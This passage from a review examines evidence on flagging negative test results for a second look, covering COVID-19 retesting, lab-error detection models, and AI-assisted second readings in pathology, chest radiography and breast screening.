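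### Who gets a second COVID-19 test

The largest body of evidence on repeating negative tests comes from COVID-19 testing. MacKenzie and colleagues found 40 false negatives among 1,009 retested patients (4.0%) at the University of Chicago's hospital. Known contact with a case, loss of smell or taste, and raised lactate dehydrogenase all increased the odds of a false negative. A history of cancer reduced the odds to about a fifth (95% interval 0.05 to 0.6).

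Known contact would probably be the most useful of these for a flag, because it was a strong predictor and fairly common. Among patients with a recorded answer, 58.8% of those with false negatives had a known contact, compared with 11.3% of the others. If patients with missing records were similar, about 18% of retested patients with a known contact had a false negative, compared with about 2% of those without. Loss of smell or taste would find few cases, because only 7.7% of patients with false negatives reported it.

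Zhu and colleagues report that at Northwestern, in the same city and the same months, 72 of the 1,204 patients who had exactly two tests (6%) went from negative to positive. The 1,204 include some patients whose first result was positive or indeterminate. Among the 1,016 whose first result was negative, the share was 7.1%.

The University of Chicago retested nearly all inpatients with symptoms after 48 hours, while Northwestern left the decision to each doctor. Doctors are more likely to retest patients they suspect of having the disease, which raises the share of retests that come back positive. Northwestern's doctors also waited longer. The median gap between tests among the 72 patients was 202 hours, more than eight days, so some may have caught the virus in between.

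The chance of a later positive also depended on which assay was used first. At Northwestern, about 12% of first negatives from a rapid assay called ID NOW were followed by a positive, compared with 3% of those from the more sensitive Xpert assay. ID NOW needed about 200 times as much virus to give a positive result, and the second test often used a better assay.

Three other studies show how much the yield of re-testing can vary. *Utility of repeat testing for COVID-19* and *Retesting for severe acute respiratory coronavirus virus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* cover routine repeat tests. In *Sensitivity of RT-PCR testing of upper respiratory tract samples for SARS-CoV-2*, a laboratory re-tested stored samples from patients whose doctors had diagnosed COVID-19 despite a negative test.

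| Source | Who had a retest | Retested | Positive on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility of repeat testing for COVID-19* | Mostly patients with suspicious symptoms or scans | 275 | 1 (0.4%) |
| *Retesting for severe acute respiratory coronavirus virus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* | A mixture, most often patients awaiting surgery | 418 | 15 (3.6%) |
| MacKenzie and colleagues | Nearly all inpatients with symptoms | 1,009 | 40 (4.0%) |
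| Zhu and colleagues | Patients chosen by their doctors | 1,016 | 72 (7.1%) |
| *Sensitivity of RT-PCR testing of upper respiratory tract samples for SARS-CoV-2* | Patients with a clinical diagnosis, same sample on another assay | 64 | 27 (42%) |

Suspicion alone doesn't guarantee that retesting will find many false negatives, as the first row shows. *Utility of retesting for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 in hospitalized patients* describes a hospital where specialists judged 38 patients highly likely to have COVID-19. Half tested positive on the first test. The other 19 had a second test within 24 hours, all were negative again, and the hospital dropped the policy. Those 19 patients may not have had COVID-19, or the second test may have missed it for the same reason as the first. The 27 positives in the last row came from running a different assay on samples the laboratory already had,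 so those patients didn't need a new swab.

None of these percentages is the share of infected people the test misses. In the study of stored samples, the first test missed 18% of infected patients, but only 4.3% of its negative results were wrong, because most people tested were not infected.

MacKenzie and colleagues think 4.0% is probably an underestimate, because not every patient with a negative result was retested. The hospital may have missed more than 40 cases. But the share of all negatives that were wrong could be lower than 4.0%, because the patients it didn't retest included those with another clear diagnosis, who were less likely to have COVID-19. However, patients whose infections both tests missed count as true negatives, which lowers the estimate.

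Zhu and colleagues conclude that the yield fell to 1.7% with a third test and to zero with a fourth. Those figures count only patients who were positive on every test after the first. A patient with two negatives followed by a positive falls into a category for mixed results, so the figures do not measure how many infections a third or fourth test found.

### A model for flagging negatives at admission

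Ghazi, Simonov and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting patients with false negative SARS-CoV-2 testing at hospital admission*, came closest to building a working flag. Using records from five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, they trained a logistic regression on 2,666 patients who tested positive and 25,382 who tested negative and were not retested. Its inputs were routine data such as age, temperature, oxygen level and white blood cell count. They then applied it to 3,511 other patients who had first tested negative and were tested again within four days of admission. The second test was positive for 61 of them (1.7%).

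The model had an AUC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.83). With the cut-off at the 90th percentile of its training scores, it flagged 536 of the retested patients and caught 35 of the 61 false negatives. That is one case for every 15 retests, compared with one for every 58 without the model. If the hospitals had flagged patients from among everyone whose first test was negative, they would have needed up to 77 retests per case, the number if none of the patients who were never retested were infected.

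A hospital would need to correct the probabilities before comparing them with a retest threshold. The model's average prediction was 28% for the 61 patients with false negatives and 10% for the other retested patients, which adds up to about 360 predicted cases, six times the number found. Most of the gap probably arises because the model estimates the chance that a newly admitted patient has COVID-19, without allowing for the negative result. The training data also counted every patient with a single negative test as healthy, which is the labelling problem described earlier.

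Doctors had found all 61 cases without the model, and in about half the cases they had ordered the retest because they already suspected COVID-19. To learn whether flagging patients would reveal additional cases, a hospital would have to retest the flagged patients whom doctors would not otherwise retest. The Yale data included roughly 2,100 such patients.

### A Bayesian model for home antibody tests

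In 2020, Donnat and colleagues addressed a similar problem with a model that combines symptoms, risk factors and a home antibody test. Unlike the simple post-test formula, it treats the test's sensitivity and specificity as uncertain. It starts from published figures and gives each person a provisional diagnosis, drawn at random according to their current probability of infection. Without needing anyone's true infection status, it then uses those diagnoses to re-estimate the test's accuracy and the frequency of each symptom, and repeats the process.

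In simulations with a test that was 70% sensitive and 70% specific, the model's diagnoses were correct about 87% of the time, roughly 16 percentage points better than the test alone. The researchers also applied the model to 117 British health workers. One man tested negative despite a dry cough, breathlessness and fever, but he had taken the test less than 10 days after his illness. The model still classified him as negative, but with a wide range of uncertainty, which the researchers took as a sign of a possible false negative. They had no reference test for anyone in the group and did not check the flags against later outcomes, so the model's accuracy at finding real false negatives is unknown.

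### Repeat blood tests in children

In Israel, children often arrive at an emergency department a few hours after a blood test in the community, and doctors repeat it. Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shall we repeat?*, tried to predict which repeats were necessary. They used 7,813 visits from 2016 to 2023 in which a child had the same test twice within 12 hours. The tests were blood counts, electrolytes (sodium and potassium) and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Their model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, used the community results and basic facts such as age and sex.

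A repeat was necessary under the main definition if a normal value had become abnormal. The researchers reported the model's performance at two cut-offs, one chosen to maximize accuracy and the other to miss no necessary repeats.

| | Blood count | Electrolytes | C-reactive protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats that were necessary | 13.3% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Highest accuracy | 91.8% | 89.1% | 79.2% |
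| Necessary repeats missed at that cut-off | 10.2% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Accuracy of never repeating | 86.7% | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with no necessary repeat missed | 73.9% | 67.3% | 55.4% |
| Repeats avoided with none missed | 60.6% | 51.0% | 36.4% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model chooses which tests to repeat. For C-reactive protein, never repeating the test would be more accurate than the model at its best, but it would miss every necessary repeat. At a cut-off where its accuracy is only 55.4%, the model would spare more than a third of the children a repeat without missing a necessary one. The researchers chose this cut-off knowing which repeats were necessary, so a hospital that had to set one in advance would probably miss a few.

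The study also provides little evidence about false negatives in the sense used here, because a value can change as the child's illness progresses even if the first result was correct. Under a second definition, a repeat was necessary if the value had changed by at least 20%. Lowering that limit to 2.5% raised the share of necessary repeats to up to 83%. Shuchami and colleagues did not examine whether the repeats affected the children's care or health.

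### Why false positives are easier to study

Wheeler's *Personalizing HIV Testing through Machine Learning* describes a model developed at a Pittsburgh laboratory to identify false positives rather than false negatives. The laboratory's HIV screening test gives separate readings for antibodies to HIV-1, antibodies to HIV-2 and the viral protein p24. Staff noticed that false positives often had unusual patterns, such as a weak signal or a reaction to all three. They trained a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups, to separate true from false positives using only these readings.

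Of 408 positive screens with a known final diagnosis, 142 were false. The model identified 119 of these and wrongly classed 3 true positives as false. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 95.1% in a set of 535 cases that also included 127 confirmed negatives. Wheeler does not report results from a separate group of patients, so performance on new samples may be lower.

Researchers can study false positives like these because laboratories routinely confirm a positive HIV screen, usually with a test for the virus's genetic material. The Pittsburgh team knew the true status of 90% of the people with positive screens, but only 127 of about 60,000 negative screens (0.2%) had a confirmatory test. Training a model to find false negatives would have required confirming thousands more, which would have revealed few or no missed infections. This selective checking also creates the verification bias discussed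 earlier.

Mistakes by a false-positive model are also less dangerous than mistakes by a false-negative model. Every positive sample in Wheeler's workflow still gets follow-up testing, so the three misclassified patients might have waited an extra day for their results. If a false-negative model fails to flag someone, that person may not be tested again.

### Mislabelled samples

To train a model to detect mislabelled tubes, researchers can swap results between patients. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) did this with blood counts from a German hospital in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*. Unlike an ordinary delta check, their model uses changes in several measurements together. With three measurements, it was about 90% accurate when half the samples were swapped. But at the 0.5% error rate that the researchers assume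 for practice, those results imply that only about 1 alert in 20 would be correct at the same cut-off.

A stricter cut-off can make a larger share of alerts correct. Graham and Master (2025), discussing *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood ... errors*, say that clinicians at their children's hospital in Philadelphia wanted about 20% of alerts to be correct, and that the model could reach this in simulated data while missing few errors. They also found a way to check the model without confirming individual cases. The number of errors it detected fell when the hospital began scanning barcodes on patients and tubes, which prevents mislabelling. The hospital was still working to put the model into use.

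An Australian team has tested such a model on live samples. *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood ..." Errors* (2023) covers 38,187 blood counts that had passed a public hospital's routine checks over 22 weeks. Each week, the laboratory took the five samples with the highest scores and tested their blood group and other red cell markers. It found 12 mislabelled tubes among 110 samples (10.9%). Because the laboratory tested a fixed number of samples each week, it only needed the model to rank them well.

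The study didn't check unflagged samples, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Graham cites an error rate of about 1 in 3,500. At that rate, there would be about 11 mislabelled tubes in total, and the model would have found essentially all of them. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.17 undetected errors per 1,000 samples. At that rate, there would be about 121, and the model would have found a tenth of them.

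There is still little evidence from routine use. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviewed research on AI in clinical chemistry up to August 2026 and found mainly retrospective or internally validated studies. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether flagging negative laboratory results for a retest improves patients' health.

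## Second readings of pathology slides and chest radiographs

When a biopsy slide or chest X-ray is read a second time, it is usually because a program's result differed from that of the person who read it first.

### How a disagreement sends a case back

A pathologist or radiologist reads the image and writes a report as usual. A program then scores the same image for abnormalities, and software compares the result with the report. If the score for an abnormality is above a cut-off and the report doesn't mention it, the case goes on a list for a second reading, often with the suspicious area highlighted. The first reader finishes before seeing the program's result, so a wrong suggestion can't sway the first reading.

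The comparison is simple if the report uses fixed categories, such as "benign", "in situ" and "invasive" for a breast biopsy. Chest X-ray reports are usually free text, which software first has to convert into a list of findings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ChestEye Quality, a commercial system that does this with fixed rules. A simple rule might record a nodule whenever the word "nodule" appears without "no" in front of it. The system raises a flag only for findings that could matter if missed, including nodules, rib fractures and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but not for a worn spine.

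Errors in the conversion create false flags. Suppose a radiologist writes "known extensive disease" about a patient with tumours throughout both lungs. The program detects nodules, but the conversion software finds none in the report, so the report is flagged even though the radiologist saw them. In a random sample of 529 flagged reports, 94 (18%) contained vague wording of this sort. Comparing findings can also miss real mistakes. If a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, the report and the program both list a nodule, and no flag appears.

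Newer models can compare a report with its image. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), a review, describes a test in which researchers added false findings to chest X-ray reports or deleted true ones. Models that had both the image and the report detected these errors better than models that had only the text. Errors planted by researchers may be easier to detect than the ones radiologists make.

### Cervical smears in the 1990s

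Hospitals first used this kind of system on a large scale for cervical smears. A technician searches each slide for a few abnormal cells among many normal ones and can easily miss them. US rules required laboratories to rescreen a random 10% of negative smears. In the mid-1990s, two automated systems offered a more careful way to choose the slides or images to review again. The FDA approved one of them, AutoPap 300 QC, in September 1995. According to CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, the approvals for AutoPap and the other system, PAPNET, covered only smears a person had already read as negative.

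AutoPap gave each slide a score and selected roughly the top 10% for rescreening. *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) compared this with random selection on 14,914 smears first read as negative at six centres. The AutoPap group contained three to five times as many false negatives as a random 10%. It included 35% of all false negatives, and 52% of those with at least a low-grade precancerous lesion. The researchers could calculate these percentages because technicians rescreened every slide, selected or not, which few later studies have done. Slides with lesions that both human readings missed still counted as true negatives.

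PAPNET used a neural network to pick the 128 most suspicious images from every smear, rather than to select which slides to review. A technician looked through the images on a screen and returned to the microscope if anything seemed abnormal. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) describes the system's routine use at a Sydney laboratory. Of 54,658 smears first read as negative, staff reclassified 266 (about 1 in 200) as abnormal. Most of the new findings were low-grade. Biopsies confirmed 22 high-grade lesions, 7 of which the PAPNET review had graded too low.

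Technicians could review 126 smears a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 under the microscope. At that rate, the Sydney laboratory spent about 20 working days of a technician's time for each confirmed high-grade lesion. The laboratory also mixed in 1,022 smears that staff had already called abnormal. The PAPNET review caught all 124 smears with high-grade lesions or cancer but classified 112 of the milder ones as normal. This check is useful, but lesions that staff noticed the first time may be easier to find than those they missed.

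The yield was much lower among smears that had already been read twice. O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, applied the system to 5,478 such smears from US Air Force clinics. The system flagged 1,614 of them (29%) for microscopic review, and an expert panel reclassified only 6, all as mildly atypical. Each reclassification cost between $5,825 and $33,781.

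PAPNET later left the US market, mainly because of the cost per abnormal case and the trouble of sending slides away for scanning, according to Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, 2009). AutoPap stayed on the market by moving from second readings to first readings, with a version the FDA approved in 1998. Its successor, FocalPoint, lets laboratories report up to a quarter of slides as negative without anyone looking at them.

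### Breast and prostate biopsies

In December 2019, the pathology laboratory of Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel began using the program Galen Breast to check breast biopsies after a pathologist had read them. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) reports on 5,954 cases from March 2020 to June 2021. The program raised an alert if it found signs of invasive cancer in a biopsy the pathologist had called benign or in situ, or signs of an in situ lesion in one called benign. In situ lesions are abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. The program's in situ category also includes atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer.

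| Alert | Pathologist's first diagnosis | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | Benign | 272 |
| Invasive cancer | In situ | 81 |
| In situ lesion | Benign | 237 |

About 4,485 of the biopsies were benign. Some may have had both kinds of alert, so the share flagged was between 6% and 11%. Three quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis, usually because harmless tissue such as dead fat looked like cancer. For the other quarter, pathologists ordered more sections or stains. The alerts highlighted the suspicious area, and reviewing them added only about 1% to pathologists' time, not counting the laboratory's work on the extra sections.

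Sandbank and colleagues write that the program found several missed cancers, but they do not give a total, so the yield is unknown. Of the four examples they describe, two were biopsies called in situ, with known or suspected tiny areas of invasion, that turned out to contain larger or more definite invasive cancers. Pathologists had called the other two benign, and these turned out to be atypical ductal hyperplasia, which is not cancer. The examples show that alerts can correct a diagnosis in ways that matter for treatment, but none is a cancer that a pathologist had called benign.

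The paper also reports a sensitivity of 98.1% for invasive cancer in routine use. But the reference standard was the pathologists' own final report, which can miss cancers too. Better evidence comes from a separate set of 436 biopsies that two specialists read independently. The program detected all four invasive cancers that one of the specialists had read as benign.

A newer study of prostate biopsies, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), gives the totals that the Maccabi paper lacks. It tested the program Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists had to lock their report before seeing the program's result. The two hospitals that completed this phase had 386 cases, and the protocol required adjudication of 142 (37%) because the program's result differed from the pathologist's on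 the diagnosis or the grade of cancer. Pathologists changed 21 reports. Nineteen changes were to the grade, and the other two moved a biopsy out of the benign category, one to low-grade cancer and one to "suspicious". Those two were roughly 3% of the about 65 benign biopsies in this phase.

The pathologist in the low-grade case had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain to check it, but expected the program to resolve the question. Without the program, the pathologist might have ordered the stain. A locked first report can therefore differ from the one a pathologist would have written alone. The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because adjudication and data entry took too long.

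A second reading can't find cancer that the needle missed. Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI*, looked for subtle changes in benign tissue that might indicate a tumour elsewhere in the prostate. They used biopsies from 232 men, half of whom were diagnosed with significant cancer within 30 months. The model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. A flag from such a model would be a reason for another biopsy rather than a second reading. The model's probabilities would need the prevalence correction described earlier, because half the men in the study had cancer.

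### Chest X-rays: 151 disagreements for each confirmed miss

Topff and colleagues ran the ChestEye software on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at a Dutch general hospital and a cancer centre had already reported. Its findings disagreed with the reports on 5,289 of them (21.1%). A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed all the disagreements and judged that the original report had missed a clinically relevant finding in 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these: 25 nodules, 6 pneumothoraces and 4 areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. That is about 151 disagreements for each confirmed miss.

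The outside radiologist made this workable by screening out most of the disagreements, which were obviously false. This review took about 3 seconds per case, or less than 5 hours in total and under 9 minutes per confirmed miss. The hospitals' radiologists had to look at only 47 cases, and three quarters of those were real misses. Only 0.7% of the disagreements were confirmed misses, which is below the 1.3% retest threshold in the earlier example. But a second look this quick can be worthwhile at a much lower probability than a retest.

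The review was fast, and nobody checked a sample of the 5,242 dismissed disagreements, so the number of real misses among them is unknown. The outside radiologist also had no earlier images for comparison, which explains 3 of the 12 cases the hospitals rejected. In those 3, the finding was already known and had not changed.

Other systems have had very different yields.

| Images | Cases read | Disagreements or flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per confirmed miss |
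|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Topff and colleagues | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Chest X-rays reported as normal, an earlier study they cite | 4,208 | 694 | 103 | 7 |
| Emergency CT, only nodules over 6 mm, another study they cite | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 |
| Chest CT, any difference in nodules | 650 | 546 | 2 | 273 |

The last row comes from *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), which counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules as a disagreement. The emergency system was limited to one kind of finding above a minimum size. How a service defines a disagreement and a relevant miss may therefore affect the yield as much as the quality of the image model does.

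The largest recent dataset comes from LungIMPACT, a British trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI program and the radiology report disagreed, in either direction, on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). According to the abstract, expert review found something actionable in 6,750 of these disagreements (23.9%), but that number appears to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The paper's breakdown lists 4,994 actionable findings among 26,505 reviewed cases (18.8%). Most were incidental findings for the general practitioner to follow up, while 1,231 led to a recommendation for CT because of suspected lung cancer or a nodule.

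The trial also followed patients to see who developed lung cancer, which gives a rough measure of sensitivity. Of 558 people diagnosed, 86 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal, and the program called 53 of those (62%) abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both readings were abnormal. A second reading might have shortened that time, but probably not by the full 68 days, because cancers that radiologists miss may also be harder to diagnose later. The program may have marked something other than the cancer in some of the 53 X-rays.

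### Flagging when either reader is positive

A second-reading system can recover a miss only if the program and the person make different mistakes. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared the mistakes of a program and a physician on 920 emergency patients at a Turkish hospital who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. The program, hChestXR, and one emergency physician each looked for eight findings on the X-ray, with the CT report as the reference standard. The researchers then calculated the results of counting a finding as positive when either reader reported it, and of counting it only when both did.

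| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Findings missed | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 333 | 181 |
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 468 | 462 |
| Either positive | 90.0% | 90.0% | 123 | 615 |
| Both positive | 45.0% | 99.5% | 678 | 28 |

Compared with the program alone, the either-reader rule raises sensitivity by 17 percentage points and lowers specificity by 7. Most of the lost specificity comes from the physician, who adds 434 false findings to the program's 181. For a flag on negative readings, the better comparison is with the physician alone. The physician gave 6,134 negative answers, and the program would have flagged 498 of them. Of these flags, 345 (69%) were real findings and 153 were false.

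The program detected 74% of the findings that the physician missed and 73% of those that the physician saw. The program's errors were therefore close to independent of the physician's, unlike the errors of the repeated laboratory tests described earlier. The program caught 31 of the 32 pneumothoraces that the physician missed, but only 44 of the 66 missed nodules or masses.

In ordinary practice, the yield would be far below 69%, because three quarters of these patients had at least one of the eight findings on CT and the physician read the X-rays without any clinical information. Suppose the program performed equally well in a service where only 1 in 500 negative answers was wrong. Among 10,000 negative answers, it would flag about 15 of the 20 misses and about 270 correct negatives, for a yield of 5%. Doctors could also see the program's output when deciding whether to order a CT, which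 may have brought more patients with positive results into the study.

The gain is smaller if a hospital already has two people read each image, as many breast screening programmes do. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covers 3,902 emergency head scans. The programs flagged 24 brain haemorrhages that the first radiologist missed, but a second radiologist found 16 of them without help and missed the other 8. Nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had read as negative.

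### Cut-offs, probabilities and patient outcomes

None of these systems used a calibrated probability to decide which cases to send back, and few of the studies followed patients.

| Source | What prompted a second look | What researchers recorded about patients |
|---|---|---|
| Farnsworth and colleagues | A technician's view of 128 selected images | Biopsy results, where available |
| Sandbank and colleagues | A score above a cut-off set for 95% specificity | Four examples of changed diagnoses |
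| Topff and colleagues | A detected finding that the report left out | No outcomes |
| Browning and colleagues | A different diagnosis or grade | Treatment after the 21 changed reports |
| Damar and Yaman | A score above 50 out of 100, in a simulation | No outcomes that flags could have affected |
| Woznitza and colleagues | A difference between program and report | Time to CT, diagnosis and treatment, and cancer stage |

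Galen Breast adds up the probabilities of several cancer-related features at each point on a slide, averages the sums over a small area and uses the highest average as its score. A large biopsy has more places where a high value can occur by chance, so the score isn't the probability that the patient has cancer. ChestEye calculates a probability for each finding, but Topff and colleagues did not test whether those probabilities were accurate. Damar and Yaman could not check calibration because the hospital's system did not give them scores of 50 or below.

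In the Dutch study, 1 disagreement in 96 was a confirmed miss at the cancer centre, compared with 1 in 188 at the general hospital, even though both used the same software. A calibrated probability that accounted for the type of patient could have reflected that difference.

Browning and colleagues come closest to linking second readings with patient care. Panels at the two hospitals judged that 5 of the 21 changed reports could have affected the patient's care. The man whose biopsy changed from benign to low-grade cancer was then monitored regularly, which would help him only if the tumour would otherwise have caused harm.

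LungIMPACT measured outcomes in a randomised trial, but it tested using the program to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue, not to trigger second readings. The median time to a report was 34 hours on days with prioritisation and 47 hours on days without. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports, a limit that would also apply to cancers found by a second reading.

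## Breast screening: second readings and extra MRI, judged by later cancers

Researchers who flag negative mammograms can usually find out later which ones were wrong, because most missed cancers are diagnosed either at the next screen or before it, as interval cancers. Screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of women and invite them back after two or three years, and in many countries a registry records the interval cancers. Salim and colleagues put the usual Swedish rates at about 2 interval cancers and 5 cancers found at the next screen per 1,000 women.

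Interval cancers, which appear between screens, are usually worse than cancers found at the next screen, because they tend to be aggressive and already cause symptoms. But finding an extra cancer at screening doesn't always prevent an interval cancer, because the next screen might have found it anyway. In the British records that Kelly and colleagues used, the next screen found more than twice as many cancers as appeared between screens. Google's program flagged 25% of the interval cancers and, judging by the study's other figures, about the same share of the next-round cancers. The next screen would therefore have found about 7 in 10 of the later cancers that the program flagged. So studies need to count interval cancers as well as extra cancers found.

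### Second readings after two radiologists have found nothing

The simplest system leaves ordinary screening unchanged and adds a check at the end. MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider, introduced such a check in 2021. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decided if they disagreed. If the result was negative but the program Mia flagged the case for recall, another experienced radiologist looked at the images again with the suspicious areas marked. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports the results in three phases.

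| Phase | Mammograms | Flagged | Extra recalls | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at one site | 3,746 | 396 (10.6%) | 6 | 6 |
| Pilot at four sites | 9,112 | 1,024 (11.2%) | 22 | 13 |
| Routine use at four sites | 15,953 | 1,186 (7.4%) | 48 | 11 |

The phases add up to 28,811 mammograms, but the second pilot included the months and site of the first. The study's totals of 24 extra cancers and 70 extra recalls come from the last two phases, which covered 25,065 mammograms. The recall rate rose by 0.28 percentage points.

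Radiologists reviewed 92 flagged mammograms for each extra cancer. Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter cut-off in the last two phases would have flagged 731 mammograms instead of 2,210 and still caught 21 of the 24 cancers. The other 1,479 flagged mammograms included only 3 of the cancers, about 1 in 500. A service choosing a cut-off should look at this marginal yield, because the average of 1 in 92 makes the extra flags look much more productive than they were.

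Ng and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 94.1% to 98.4% in routine use. Both figures are too high because follow-up lasted only 2 to 9 months, before most interval cancers had appeared. Staff of Kheiron, which made Mia, co-wrote the study.

The company took no part in the main analysis of GEMINI, a Scottish study of a newer version of Mia. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes Mia's use in Aberdeen in 2023. The program flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women (12.4%) after a negative double reading. A panel of two or three senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Seven of the 11 were invasive and four were in situ, three of them high-grade.

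The panel settled 63% of the flags within 30 seconds. If each flag took the midpoint of its time band, the panel spent about 12 hours in total, or a little over an hour per cancer. In more than half of the dismissed cases, the readers looked at the woman's earlier mammograms and saw no notable change. The program did not use earlier mammograms, so adding them might remove many of the false flags.

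Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to a third reader during routine screening, so at least one radiologist had probably noticed something suspicious before the final decision not to recall. Flagging cases for re-testing can therefore help correct doubtful judgements as well as oversights.

For GEMINI's headline result, De Vries and colleagues combined this check with a simulation. They estimate that a hospital could find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer human readings and no increase in recalls. The extra cancers came from the flag, which on its own increased readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The reduction in readings came from the simulation, in which the program replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was negative.

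The program could not flag 4,992 women because a computer session that timed out after 30 minutes kept their images from reaching it, and its exclusion rules ruled out another 1,260. The hospital also used cut-offs from older data, although the company had recommended recalibration. The program recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The first round of three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet complete.

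### PRAIM: an alert during the first reading

In Germany, screening finds only about 70% of cancers despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that alerts radiologists while they read mammograms. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

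The program, made by the company Vara, tags the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist calls one of these unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists used the program for 260,739 women. The score was high enough for an alert in 3,959 of them, but the alert appeared for only 2,233 because the radiologist had often already noticed something. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

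| | Hungary, last two phases | GEMINI | PRAIM, women read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the flag appears | After double reading | After double reading | After one radiologist's reading |
| Flags reviewed | 2,210 (8.8%) | 1,345 (12.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) |
| Recalls | 70 | 55 | 541 |
| Cancers | 24 | 11 | 204 |
| Flags per cancer | 92 | 122 | 11 |

PRAIM's yield is much higher partly because its cut-off was stricter. Its alerts also came earlier, when only one radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. In the German programme, one suspicious reading is enough to send a mammogram to a consensus meeting, so the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, screening would have missed without the alert. The Hungarian and Scottish flags appeared only after double reading was negative, so all the cancers found through them were additional.

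To measure the effect of the whole system, Eisemann and colleagues compared two groups of women. In the AI group, at least one radiologist had read the woman's mammograms with the program, and in the control group, none had. This comparison is difficult because radiologists could choose which software to use for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with the program, because that was quick, and the rest with their usual software. As a result, the program had tagged 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

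Eisemann and colleagues gave each mammogram a weight to correct for this difference and for which radiologists had read it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, screening found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. More than half of the difference in cancers comes from the adjustment. Without it, the AI group would have had 16% more recalls.

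Some adjustment was necessary, but this one used only whether the program had tagged a mammogram as normal, not the full score. Among mammograms without the tag, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This may have left the AI group with slightly more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the program. The difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a moderate bias is possible.

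The 204 cancers found after alerts were 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The alert could therefore account for most of the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000, but only if the other radiologist would have caught few of those cancers. In situ cancers made up 0.6 per 1,000 of the difference. Invasive cancers rose by only 7.8%, with an interval from a 4.3% fall to a 21.3% rise. Some in situ cancers would later become invasive and others never would, so finding more of them makes overdiagnosis a greater concern.

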